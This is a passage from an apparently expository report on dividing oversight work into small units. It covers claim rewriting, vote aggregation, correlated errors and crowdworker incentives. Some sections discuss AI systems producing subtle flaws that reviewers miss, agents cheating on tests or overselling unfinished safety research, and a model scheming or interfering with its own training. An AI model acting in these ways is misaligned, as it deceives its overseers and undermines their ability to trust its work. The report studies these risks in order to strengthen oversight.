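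A rewrite can also contain too much detail. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957" identifies the right person, but a worker has to confirm her birthday, which most articles about her won't mention. Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular facts", which include enough detail to make a claim unambiguous and as little else as possible. In a test on 812 claims, between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewrites, depending on the method, contained unnecessary detail that could make a sound claim fail. The worker would then be right to reject the rewritten sentence, but only because of the added detail.

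Gunjal and Durrett also tested 726 claims from biographies of people who shared a name with someone else. An automatic checker had to reach the same verdict as human annotators and use evidence about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Correct overall | Correct on unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible fact | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Cautious rewrite | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
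| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Simple rewrite | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

All the rewrites helped, but the checker still got most unsupported claims wrong. Molecular facts had no clear lead in overall accuracy, but they gave the right amount of detail more often, doing so for 52% of a sample of 25 claims, compared with 24% for cautious rewrites and 16% for simple ones.

Even a perfect rewrite under this definition leaves out what a sentence implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and hears that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, the reply implies "no". Choi and colleagues deliberately don't require a rewrite to preserve such implications. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same point about splitting claims. The problem affects arithmetic less. The survey cites VeriFin, which checks financial claims against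 company filings. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

### When splitting a claim helps

Research on automatic fact-checking has produced mixed results on whether to split claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites earlier systems that became more accurate by checking small parts, but also evidence that splitting too finely does harm. Leaving claims whole is also risky, since a recurring error in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) was to accept a claim with several parts because the evidence supported some of them.

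Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Three PhD students judged the parts and marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. For the rumours classed as either true or false, the researchers then asked a model whether each was true, giving it different information each time.

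| What the model received | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.549 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.596 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

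Splitting a claim clearly helped only when each part had evidence matched to it and a correct verdict. When a model supplied the verdicts and the evidence was not matched to the parts, splitting did much worse than leaving the claim whole. On a second, larger set of claims, splitting without verdicts or matched evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

The experiment tested models, and the mystery studies suggest that people would also struggle with a lot of loosely related evidence, though they might cope better than models. Someone also has to find the right sentences for each unit. In this experiment people did so by hand, which takes much of the effort that splitting is supposed to save.

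Akhter and colleagues also found that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters. A second model was worse at judging the parts but answered "unverified" for 35% of them, compared with 16% for the first. With matched evidence, its verdicts led to an average score of 0.584, nearly as good as the first model's 0.596, although its results varied a lot between runs. An organiser should therefore let workers answer that they cannot tell from what they have, because a forced yes or no hides the context loss. The organiser should then send those units to someone with more context.

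*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes another compromise, which is to split a claim into parts to find evidence, then test whether that evidence supports the full claim. For human workers, this would mean showing the whole claim beside the part they are checking. This adds little reading when the claim is a sentence, but workers still wouldn't see the report the claim came from.

### What the remedies reach

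| Remedy | Unclear references | Cancelling evidence elsewhere | Omissions | Thinly spread meaning | Different uses of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of earlier parts | Usually | Only from earlier parts | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Context tree | Usually | If a summary includes it | Sometimes | Rarely | With fixed names |
| Related documents together | Often | If it is in the same group | No | Sometimes | With fixed labels |
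| Overview of the job | Often | Main points only | If it lists what should be there | If it names the pattern | With definitions |
| Links to the source | If the worker notices | If the worker notices | No | No | Sometimes |
| Stand-alone rewriting | Usually | No | No | No | Sometimes |

None of these reliably catches an omission or a thinly spread pattern that nobody has thought to look for, because someone has to know what is relevant to a page before they can attach useful context to it. An omission leaves nothing to attach, and if a slight bias runs through 200 pages, the relevant context for each page is the other 199.

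Omissions and bias are both easier to detect once somebody suspects them. For omissions, a rubric written in advance can list what a good climate report should contain. For a suspected bias, every worker can answer the same question about their page, such as how favourably it treats carbon capture on a scale from −2 to 2. Suppose the true lean is only 0.1 points per page and individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1. The organiser can learn almost nothing from one rating. Four ratings on each of 200 pages give an average with a standard error of about 0.035, so a lean of 0.1 would be detectable, provided that the raters' errors are independent and they don't share a bias.

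## How are many small judgements combined, and how do errors add up?

Averaging 800 ratings to look for a slight bias works because ratings that are too high partly cancel out those that are too low. For many verdicts, errors don't cancel out this way. If a recommendation in the climate report depends on a chain of 20 steps, one wrong step is enough to leave it unsupported, even if the other 19 are sound.

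An organiser usually has to combine answers twice, first merging several workers' answers about the same unit into one, and then combining the answers for all the units into a verdict on the whole.

### One answer from several workers

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Suppose an odd number of workers, m, judge a unit independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

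M(p) = Σ C(m, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (m + 1)/2 to m,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j workers from m. If each worker is right 95% of the time, a majority of three is right 99.3% of the time and a majority of five 99.9%. But if a unit is so misleading that each worker has only a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority of five gets it right only 32% of the time. Voting helps when most people would be right anyway and hurts when most would be wrong.

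Workers can also give probabilities, which the organiser combines by taking a chosen percentile. Say five workers put the chance that a step is valid at 30%, 70%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The median (the 50th percentile) is 85%, and the 25th percentile is 70%. If a step needs 75% to pass, this one passes on the median but fails on the 25th percentile. A low percentile lets a minority block a step, which makes sense if only a few people are likely to notice a flaw. Ought used a percentile rule in its tests on film reviews.

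Both rules treat all workers alike, although some are much more reliable than others. Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each worker's reliability in 1979, and most later methods build on it. Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, sets out the basic procedure:

1. Treat the majority's answer to every unit as correct for now.
2. Estimate each worker's reliability by comparing their answers with these.
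3. Work out the most likely answer to each unit, given how reliable each worker seems to be.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance. In the original version, the reliability estimate is a table showing how often a worker gives each answer for each possible true answer. This matters for review work because the organiser learns very little from the approvals of someone who approves almost everything, but a lot from their occasional rejections.

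If a worker is equally reliable on valid and invalid steps, and both kinds are equally common, the worker's vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the worker is right. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% worker outvotes five 60% workers.

Later models allow for units of varying difficulty and workers with different skills. Wortman Vaughan cites a comparison of seventeen algorithms in which the best one depended on the data, though the original model performed fairly well.

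The procedure can go wrong when there are few workers per unit. Suppose three people judge every claim, and they agree with the majority 95%, 70% and 65% of the time. The first person's weight is then 2.9 and the other two weights total 1.5, so the procedure reverses the answer on every claim where those two outvoted the first. The first person now agrees with every answer, so the procedure estimates their accuracy at 100%.

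### One verdict from many units

How much a worker's mistakes matter depends on the rule for combining judgements. Suppose sources support 60% of the facts in a biography, and checkers misjudge 5% of the supported facts and 5% of the unsupported ones. The measured score will average 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, which is only one point too low because most of the errors cancel out.

Under the weakest-link rule, which accepts an argument only if judges find every step valid, the same mistakes have a much larger effect. If an argument has n steps, all sound, and judges accept each one independently with probability a, then

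P(sound argument passes) = aⁿ.

For 20 steps and 95% accuracy, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Nearly two thirds of sound arguments fail. A majority vote at each step replaces a with M(a), which helps a great deal:

| Judges per step | Judgements needed | Step judged correctly | Sound 20-step argument passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95% | 36% |
| 3 | 60 | 99.3% | 86% |
| 5 | 100 | 99.9% | 98% |

If one judge checks each step, the judges would need to be right 99.5% of the time for a sound argument to pass 90% of the time.

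The formula also implies a limit on how finely to split an argument. Splitting each of the 20 steps in two gives judges twice as many chances to make a mistake, so a sound argument becomes more likely to pass only if their error rate per step falls by more than about half. Some steps become that much easier to judge when split, but a step that loses context may become harder.

### Accepting a flawed argument

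The opposite error is to accept an argument that contains a mistake. Let b be the probability that a judge accepts an invalid step. If k of the n steps are invalid, then

P(flawed argument passes) = aⁿ⁻ᵏbᵏ.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and is accepted only if every step is judged valid. If judges are independently right 95% of the time on both valid and invalid steps, an argument with one invalid step has a 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or 1.9%, chance of being accepted. This chance is low largely because the rule rejects most arguments, including 64% of sound ones. If half the incoming arguments are sound, 40% of the rejected ones are sound too, so a rejection is mainly a reason to check the argument again.

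Judges are also probably worse at spotting invalid steps than at recognising valid ones, because an AI system that has learned to satisfy reviewers will produce the mistakes they miss. In the last column below, each judge therefore misses a subtle flaw 60% of the time, close to the highest error rate in the RLHF experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. In every row, judges work independently and are right about valid steps 95% of the time.

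| When a step fails | Sound argument passes | Passes with one obvious flaw (missed 5% of the time) | Passes with one subtle flaw (missed 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only judge rejects it | 36% | 1.9% | 23% |
| At least 3 of 5 judges reject it | 98% | 0.1% | 67% |
| At least 2 of 5 judges reject it | 63% | under 0.1% | 22% |
| Any of 5 judges rejects it | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
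| One judge rejects it, and so do most of 5 more | 99.9% | 5% | 87% |

Majority voting reduces wrongful rejections of sound arguments, but it also accepts two thirds of the subtly flawed ones, because most judges miss the flaw at the bad step. Rejecting a step when at least two of five judges object does better than a single judge in every column, but takes five times as many judgements. The method in the last row reduces wrongful rejections with the fewest judgements, about 25 per sound argument instead of 100, but it can't catch a flaw that the first judge misses.

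An organiser could instead accept arguments with at most one failed step. With one judge per step, 74% of sound arguments would pass, but so would 40% of those with one obvious flaw. If every step is necessary to the argument, it is better to spend the extra effort checking whether the failed step is really invalid.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these figures assume that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that on 2% of valid steps everyone makes the same mistake, perhaps because a definition is missing. A sound 20-step argument contains none of these steps with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the pass rate can't go any higher than that. In general, if judges share mistakes on a fraction s of steps,

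P(sound argument passes) ≤ (1 − s)ⁿ.

If each judge is still right 95% of the time, but 2 percentage points of the 5% error rate come from mistakes that all the judges share, five judges per step will approve 66% of sound arguments. More judges could raise that by about half a percentage point.

Workers are likely to make the same mistake when they see the same fragment, as with the passage from *Pride and Prejudice*. This can also happen when they follow the same ambiguous instruction, rely on the same wrong summary from an earlier stage, or take advice from the same AI model, as the overconfident groups in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did.

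Even a weak connection between judges can matter when there are many of them. If every pair of ratings has correlation ρ, then m ratings are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the 800 ratings of the climate report, a correlation of just 0.01 leaves the equivalent of 89. The standard error rises from 0.035 to about 0.11, and a lean of 0.1 points per page disappears into the noise.

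Models that estimate workers' reliability don't solve this problem, because they base their estimates on how much the workers agree with each other. If most workers misread the same steps, the models give lower reliability scores to the few who read them correctly.

To find mistakes that judges share, an organiser needs information the judges didn't have. Experts can recheck a random sample of steps with the full report in front of them, including steps on which everyone agreed. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 2% of steps have a shared mistake, a sample of 100 will contain none of them 13% of the time. Giving some judges a different summary or a differently worded question is cheaper, and may expose a shared mistake by making the judges disagree.

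### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no available judge can answer them at all. Yin and colleagues get round this by asking a randomly chosen specialist, such as the cardiologist, about only the option in their own field. They call this partitioned human supervision. A yes gives the organiser the full answer, and a no rules out one of the K options. If the AI system avoids the excluded option on a share q of the questions where the specialist said no, its estimated accuracy is

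A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose 500 questions have five options each. On average, the randomly chosen specialist will confirm the answer to 100 of them and rule out an option on the other 400. If the system avoids the excluded option on 360 of those, then q is 0.9 and the estimate of A is 4 × 0.9 − 3, or 60%.

The estimate is noisy, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With n exclusions, the variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, which gives a standard error of 6 percentage points in this example. Full answers to the same 400 questions would have given 2.4 points. To match the precision of one full answer, the organiser needs

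1 + (K − 2)/A

exclusions, which is six here. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, the figure is 71.

The organiser can do better by also using the 100 confirmed answers. Yin and colleagues weight the two estimates by the inverse of their variances, so the more precise one counts for more. In the example, the 100 confirmed answers get 60% of the weight and the 400 exclusions get 40%. The standard error falls to 3.8 points, about what 167 full answers would give. One narrow question to a specialist is then worth about a third of a full answer from someone who knows every field.

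The method requires the excluded option to be a random choice from the wrong ones. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this if the specialists answer correctly. Letting people choose which option to rule out would make the estimate unreliable. If they always picked the least plausible option and the system never chose it, q would be 1 and the system would appear perfect. If they always picked the most tempting wrong option, and the system chose that option every time it made a mistake, a system with 60% accuracy would get an estimate of −60%.

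Mistakes by specialists matter more than they would with full answers. If 2% of the exclusions in the example rule out the correct option, the estimate falls from 60% to 56%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling noisy or biased exclusions but haven't tested them in this setting.

Their experiments involved no specialists. A program generated the exclusions for questions with known answers, so the results test the statistics but don't measure how well a real cardiologist would do. The AI system's accuracy was 78.0% on the whole of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options. Three estimates from 300 exclusions averaged 77.0%, but their standard deviation was 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for estimates from 300 full answers. Across five tests, estimates from full answers alone were off by 1.9 points on average, and adding K − 1 exclusions for each full answer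 reduced this to 1.4.

The method did worst on a task of sorting 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The system's estimated accuracy was 19% based on full answers, while exclusions alone gave 11%, with a typical standard error of 16 percentage points. On a much larger set of medical abstracts, the two estimates were 70% and 69%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point.

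Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to train AI systems. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, searched for better ways to organise a model's work on a question, with exclusions as their only feedback. Both found designs that beat the hand-made ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. The comparison somewhat favours the new designs, because the researchers ran each search twice, once with q as the score and once with the corrected estimate, and reported the better result.

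Using the corrected score instead of q lowered ADAS's accuracy on the science questions from 47.2% to 42.4%, but raised it on the medical abstracts from 61.6% to 67.8%. This is surprising, because the correction stretches noise and real differences between designs by the same factor, so it ranks any set of designs in the same order as q. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra noise that the correction adds, but chance, or the way the searching model reacts to lower numbers, seems at least as likely an explanation.

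The approach needs questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could take this form. For instance, if a large online service has a fault of unknown cause, the engineers responsible for each component can confirm that the fault isn't in theirs.

### Evidence that can fail together

Partitioned supervision avoids most of the problems of combining answers because it only needs an average over many separate questions. However, some of the most important decisions in AI safety depend on answering a single question by combining many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that existing oversight schemes can't combine evidence in this way.

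Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. The plan would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, though these agents may cheat on tests or oversell unfinished work. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

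Most oversight schemes assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about some subtasks, such as deciding how much weight an experiment deserves. If they misjudge that weight, any assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong too. A majority vote doesn't help much, because the experts may all have learned the same mistaken view of what such experiments show.

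The other difficulty is that the combined conclusion can be wrong even if every unit is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that the new system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail together, and the true risk is much higher.

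Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. A paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers then favour "not scheming" by 3¹⁰ to 1, which puts the risk at about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the system is scheming. The evidence then favours "not scheming" by only about 10 to 1, so the risk is about 1 in 11, and it would stay there even after a thousand more reassuring papers based on the same theory.

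Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents may share weights, training data and the biases of the reward model used to train them. Reviewers share blind spots, and fields share methods and assumptions. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. But a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and someone records whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing two determines the third.

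The connections between errors can also change suddenly. If the new system learns to interfere with its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed this was impossible fail at once. Something similar happened with mortgages. Before 2008, banks estimated the correlations between defaults from years when house prices had mostly risen. When prices fell across the country, loans that had looked nearly independent defaulted together.

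Current schemes mostly avoid the question of how to combine probabilities. Debate, for example, turns a claim into a deductive argument, so if every step holds, the conclusion does too. But the small judgements in a safety assessment are probabilities, and knowing each one doesn't determine the overall probability. If 20 conditions must all hold and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. It is 36% if they are independent and 95% if they all hold or all fail together. Even if workers judged each probability perfectly, somebody would still have to understand how the conditions relate to each other in order to combine them.

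Using fewer pieces of evidence would make the connections easier to understand. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its choice.

### Proposed remedies and replies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several lines of research, none of which they have tested:

- Map the connections explicitly. Some engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, use Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which uncertainties depend on which others. This works only for connections that somebody has thought of.
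- Have an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work that people can check. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict what the original research concluded, and the better its predictions, the higher the score. But if the original research shares a mistaken assumption, a condensed version that faithfully repeats the mistake will also score well.
- Measure how well agents forecast sets of related events, where they have to judge how one outcome affects the chances of another.
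- Design new oversight schemes for correlated answers, and test them by sandwiching.
- Have one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with the help of AI agents.

The last two would be the most direct tests of a non-expert workforce. Researchers could make many units depend on one false assumption and see whether any worker notices it, or whether the workers approve every unit and the organiser reports high confidence.

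Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much safety research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, although he thinks other kinds may be especially hard to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects its mistakes, but they say this takes repeated attempts. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and better experiments eventually corrected them without the error having done serious harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

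Giving each paper less weight doesn't correct for errors that the papers share. Some readers of the paper doubted that people would become overconfident. They expected reviewers who know that AI-written research contains hidden errors to give each paper less weight, so that the main harm would be slower progress. This is reasonable for a single paper. But suppose a cautious reader in the example above treats each paper as favouring safety by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Ten papers still lower the reader's estimate of the risk to 1.7%, well below the correct 9%, and thirty lower it to about 1 in 190,000. The reader has to discount the whole group of papers, which requires suspecting that they have something in common.

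A different response is to give agents only those problems where people don't have to judge the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Automated tests decided whether a method worked. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the score on three to five tests, combined as a geometric mean:

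score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Here cᵢ is the share of the possible improvement on test i that the method achieved. The geometric mean is a softer version of the weakest-link rule. If a method achieves 80% on two tests and 0% on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. When Chen and colleagues had agents work towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Using tests from different sources therefore seems to protect somewhat against a flaw in any one of them. It doesn't protect against a flaw they all share, and people still have to decide whether the tests measure the behaviour they care about.

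## What keeps workers careful when they see only fragments?

In the last section, a majority of five judges passed 98% of sound 20-step arguments when each judge was right 95% of the time. Accuracy depends partly on how hard people try. If boredom lowers each judge's accuracy to 80%, only 30% of those arguments pass.

Splitting a job gives workers several reasons to try less. Someone who checks single sentences from the climate report may not know what the report is for, and may repeat the same task two hundred times. Nobody will credit or blame them for the official's decision. The official also can't easily tell whether any one answer was careful, because checking it means redoing the work.

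Giving each unit to several people makes this worse. With five judges at 95% accuracy, one person's vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens on about one unit in 74. A worker who realises this may decide that a quick glance is enough, and if all five decide the same, the majority vote offers little protection.

### Explaining the purpose

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner tested whether people work differently when they know what their work is for. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes to mark. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each further one, down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked. They didn't know they were in an experiment.

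One group learned that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, who thanked them for it. Another group received only instructions for marking "objects of interest". The last group got the same neutral instructions and a warning that nobody would keep their work.

| | Purpose explained | No purpose given | Work to be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
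| Workers who labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Explaining the task's purpose led workers to do clearly more work but had little effect on its quality. The accuracy figures in the table give every worker equal weight. When Chandler and Kapelner gave every image equal weight and adjusted for country, the purpose group's accuracy advantage shrank to less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

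The warning had the opposite effect. It lowered accuracy by about 7 points in the analysis by image, but didn't clearly reduce the number of images people labelled. The true effect on accuracy may be larger, since more people in the warned group left without labelling anything, and they would probably have been the least careful.

Workers in the discarded group who finished did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the neutral group did, so they may have been careless mainly because they knew nobody would check. If so, an organiser who wants accuracy should focus less on inspiring workers and more on convincing them that somebody will read their answers. More output isn't always better, either. Workers were 14 points less accurate once they had labelled more than ten images, perhaps because those who did the most were rushing.

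Many workers want to know what their answers are for. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and got 148 usable responses. Nearly half wanted more information about how their annotations would be used. When a question was confusing, 69% said that knowing its purpose would have helped.

Knowing the purpose of a task can therefore affect workers' accuracy by giving them context, even if it doesn't make them try harder. Marking a cell is the same task whatever the reason for it. But a worker deciding whether a cost estimate in the climate report is "accurate enough" needs to know whether the official will use it to rank policies or to set a budget.

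### Pay and bonuses

Higher pay also tends to increase the amount of work more than its quality. Wortman Vaughan describes a 2009 experiment in which Mason and Watts paid people 1, 5 or 10 cents to sort a set of images. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately. Afterwards, the three groups said on average that 5, 8 and 13 cents, respectively, would have been fair. Mason and Watts suspected that people judge fair pay by what they receive, and that the workers on 10 cents therefore felt about as underpaid as the others and had no more reason to be careful. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, enjoyment of the puzzles predicted quality better than pay did.

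Later experiments found that money can improve quality under some conditions. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 people to proofread a 500- to 700-word article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn 50 cents. Some could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and others received the extra dollar whatever they did.

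People in both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than people with no bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper, at 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50. Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar worked because people worried that the researchers would reject poor work and pay nothing. This is supported by the fact that people with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers promised the basic payment to anyone who found a single one.

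The details of the bonus mattered in some ways but not others:

- A 5-cent bonus had no visible effect. Across the sizes tested, each extra dollar went with about 1.4 more mistakes found.
- Targets of 25% and 75% of what others found worked about equally well. A target of 100% did not clearly help, perhaps because some people gave up.
- People who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others found, although the two targets were roughly the same. The workers didn't know how many mistakes there were.

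An official might get less from reviewers by asking each to flag at least five problems than by setting no fixed number and comparing reviewers with each other.

Bonuses also improved accuracy at spotting differences between pairs of pictures, but they made little or no difference to transcription. People copying handwriting were already 95% accurate. People transcribing speech with heavy accents were only 75% accurate, but a bonus still didn't help. Ho and colleagues argue that bonuses help on tasks where extra effort improves the result. Proofreaders found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent, but people who spent longer on the recordings did no better. The researchers suggest first running a small trial at a fixed price to see whether people who take longer do better.

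When workers review the climate report, more effort should help them check whether a source contains a certain figure, because a hurried worker can easily miss a footnote. But even a large bonus may not help a non-expert judge whether a model of crop losses is sound.

### Curiosity and task order

Curiosity can keep people working on a dull job. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat, but Makes Crowdwork Better*, Law, Yin and colleagues (2016) cut a recording of an article about the tennis player Roger Federer into 30 clips and gave them to workers out of order. Workers earned 45 cents for transcribing three clips and one cent for each additional clip. Some also had to guess whom the article was about, and in some groups each finished clip revealed another clue.

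Of the people who saw no question, 31% finished all 30 clips, compared with 47% of those who gradually uncovered the article's text and 47% of those who uncovered a scrambled photograph. A question without clues had no effect. The evidence is only moderately strong because neither 47% group differed significantly from the control group in a simple comparison. Both did after the researchers adjusted for how competent people felt and how much they enjoyed the task.

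Median error rates were 4.3% without the question and about 3.5% in the two best groups, a difference that could be due to chance. People had little room to improve, and the experiment can't show whether curiosity would help with a harder task. The question also had less effect on whether people finished when they already found the article interesting. One worker quit because they thought they had guessed the answer, and someone checking a report shouldn't stop for that reason.

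The order of tasks mainly affects speed and how tiring the work feels. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan ran three experiments for *Chain Reactions* (2016), in which 183, 173 and 201 people edited sentences from research abstracts.

In one experiment, people did three tasks in a row. When the last task was simple, such as finding a repeated word, they took 15 seconds if they had just done the same task on other sentences and 18 seconds if they had done different tasks on the same sentence. But when the last task was hard, such as paraphrasing a sentence for a five-year-old, they found it less demanding if they had already worked on that sentence. In another experiment, people began typing a paraphrase after 16 seconds if they had first done two moderately easy tasks on the same sentence, and after 47 seconds if they had done no earlier tasks.

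Cai and colleagues found no difference in quality in any of the three. For the climate report, their results suggest grouping simple checks by type, so that one person checks a hundred dates, and grouping harder judgements by passage.

| What the researchers changed | Amount or speed of work | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the purpose (Chandler and Kapelner) | More | No clear change |
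| Said they would discard the work (Chandler and Kapelner) | No clear change | Worse |
| Raised pay for sorting images (Mason and Watts) | More | No clear change |
| Offered a bonus for good proofreading (Ho and colleagues) | One article each | Better |
| Offered a bonus for good transcription (Ho and colleagues) | One set of clips each | No clear change |
| Gave clues to a puzzle (Law and colleagues) | More | No clear change |
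| Grouped similar tasks (Cai and colleagues) | Faster on simple tasks | No clear change |

Most of these changes would help an organiser get a large number of units finished. The changes that affected quality altered whether workers earned more for careful work, or whether anyone would look at their work.

### Checking whether people tried

People are more honest when their dishonesty could be detected. Wortman Vaughan describes a test by Suri and colleagues in which 175 Mechanical Turk workers rolled a die at home and earned 25 cents for each point they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5, but these averaged 3.91. When 232 workers each reported thirty rolls, the average was only 3.57, perhaps because thirty sixes in a row would be obviously false, while a single false six is impossible to detect. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests giving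 each worker enough units to reveal a pattern of dishonesty, rather than giving one unit each to many workers.

Organisers commonly build such a record by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Suppose a worker checks 100 claims, five of which contain planted errors. A careful worker who catches 80% of such errors has only a 0.03% chance of missing all five, so anyone who misses them all is almost certainly not reading. The planted errors should be fairly obvious for this purpose, because if careful workers caught only 40% of them, one careful worker in 13 would miss all five and look lazy.

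Obvious planted errors test effort but not skill, so a worker can catch all of them and still miss the mistakes that an AI system has learned to make. The test questions should also have a mix of correct answers, because a worker who approves everything will score well if most of the claims are true. In a study that Hettiachchi and colleagues cite, workers did best when the test questions were spread evenly across the possible answers.

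Known-answer questions can also teach people during the job. In an experiment on drawing boxes around faces, Hettiachchi and colleagues compared five ways to improve quality: higher pay for crowded images, bonuses, splitting the task, having later workers improve earlier work, and test questions that showed people how accurate they had been. Only the test questions improved quality. The best version tested people at the start and throughout, adjusted how often it tested them, and gave warnings and bonuses based on the results. It raised accuracy by 7.5% over the ordinary task.

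Splitting the task didn't help by itself, but quick feedback did. A worker who sees only fragments normally never learns whether an answer was right, and visible tests provide some of that information. But good test questions are expensive to make, and workers can recognise and share them if the organiser reuses a small set.

A cheaper check is to give a worker the same unit twice. If the answers differ, at least one was probably a guess. But this check misses workers who approve everything, because their answers are always consistent. Comparing workers with each other, as the reliability models in the last section do, exposes people who guess at random but can penalise the one person who noticed something the others missed. Minimum response times also work badly. Workers told Huang, Fleisig and Klein that they often just wait until the time is up.

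Review by a second person is the most informative check, because the reviewer can look at the reasoning as well as the answer, but it is usually the most expensive. The organiser can save money by having the second person check a random tenth of the units. If workers don't know which tenth, they have a reason to be careful on all of them. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite evidence that people who review others' work improve their own.

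### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Test questions don't directly measure a worker's accuracy on the other 95 claims, whose correct answers the organiser doesn't know. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for this situation, in which a worker's pay depends on both their own answer and other workers' answers.

The simplest rule pays $1 whenever two workers agree about a claim. Suppose 90% of claims are true and careful workers are right 90% of the time. Two careful workers agree on 82% of claims, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. But a careful worker also approves 82% of claims, so a lazy colleague who approves everything without reading it will match them just as often and earn just as much. If both workers are lazy, they agree on every claim and always earn the dollar.

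A better rule, of a kind that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013, subtracts the agreement that would happen by chance. The organiser checks whether two workers match on a claim they both judged, then whether their answers match on two different claims:

pay = $1 × (match on the same claim) − $1 × (match on different claims)

A match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. Pay can be negative on a single claim, so the organiser would add a flat fee.

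| What the two workers do | Match on the same claim | Match on different claims | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 82% | 70.5% | 11.5 cents |
| One reads and one approves everything | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both ask the same chatbot, which approves 82% of claims | 100% | 70.5% | 29.5 cents |
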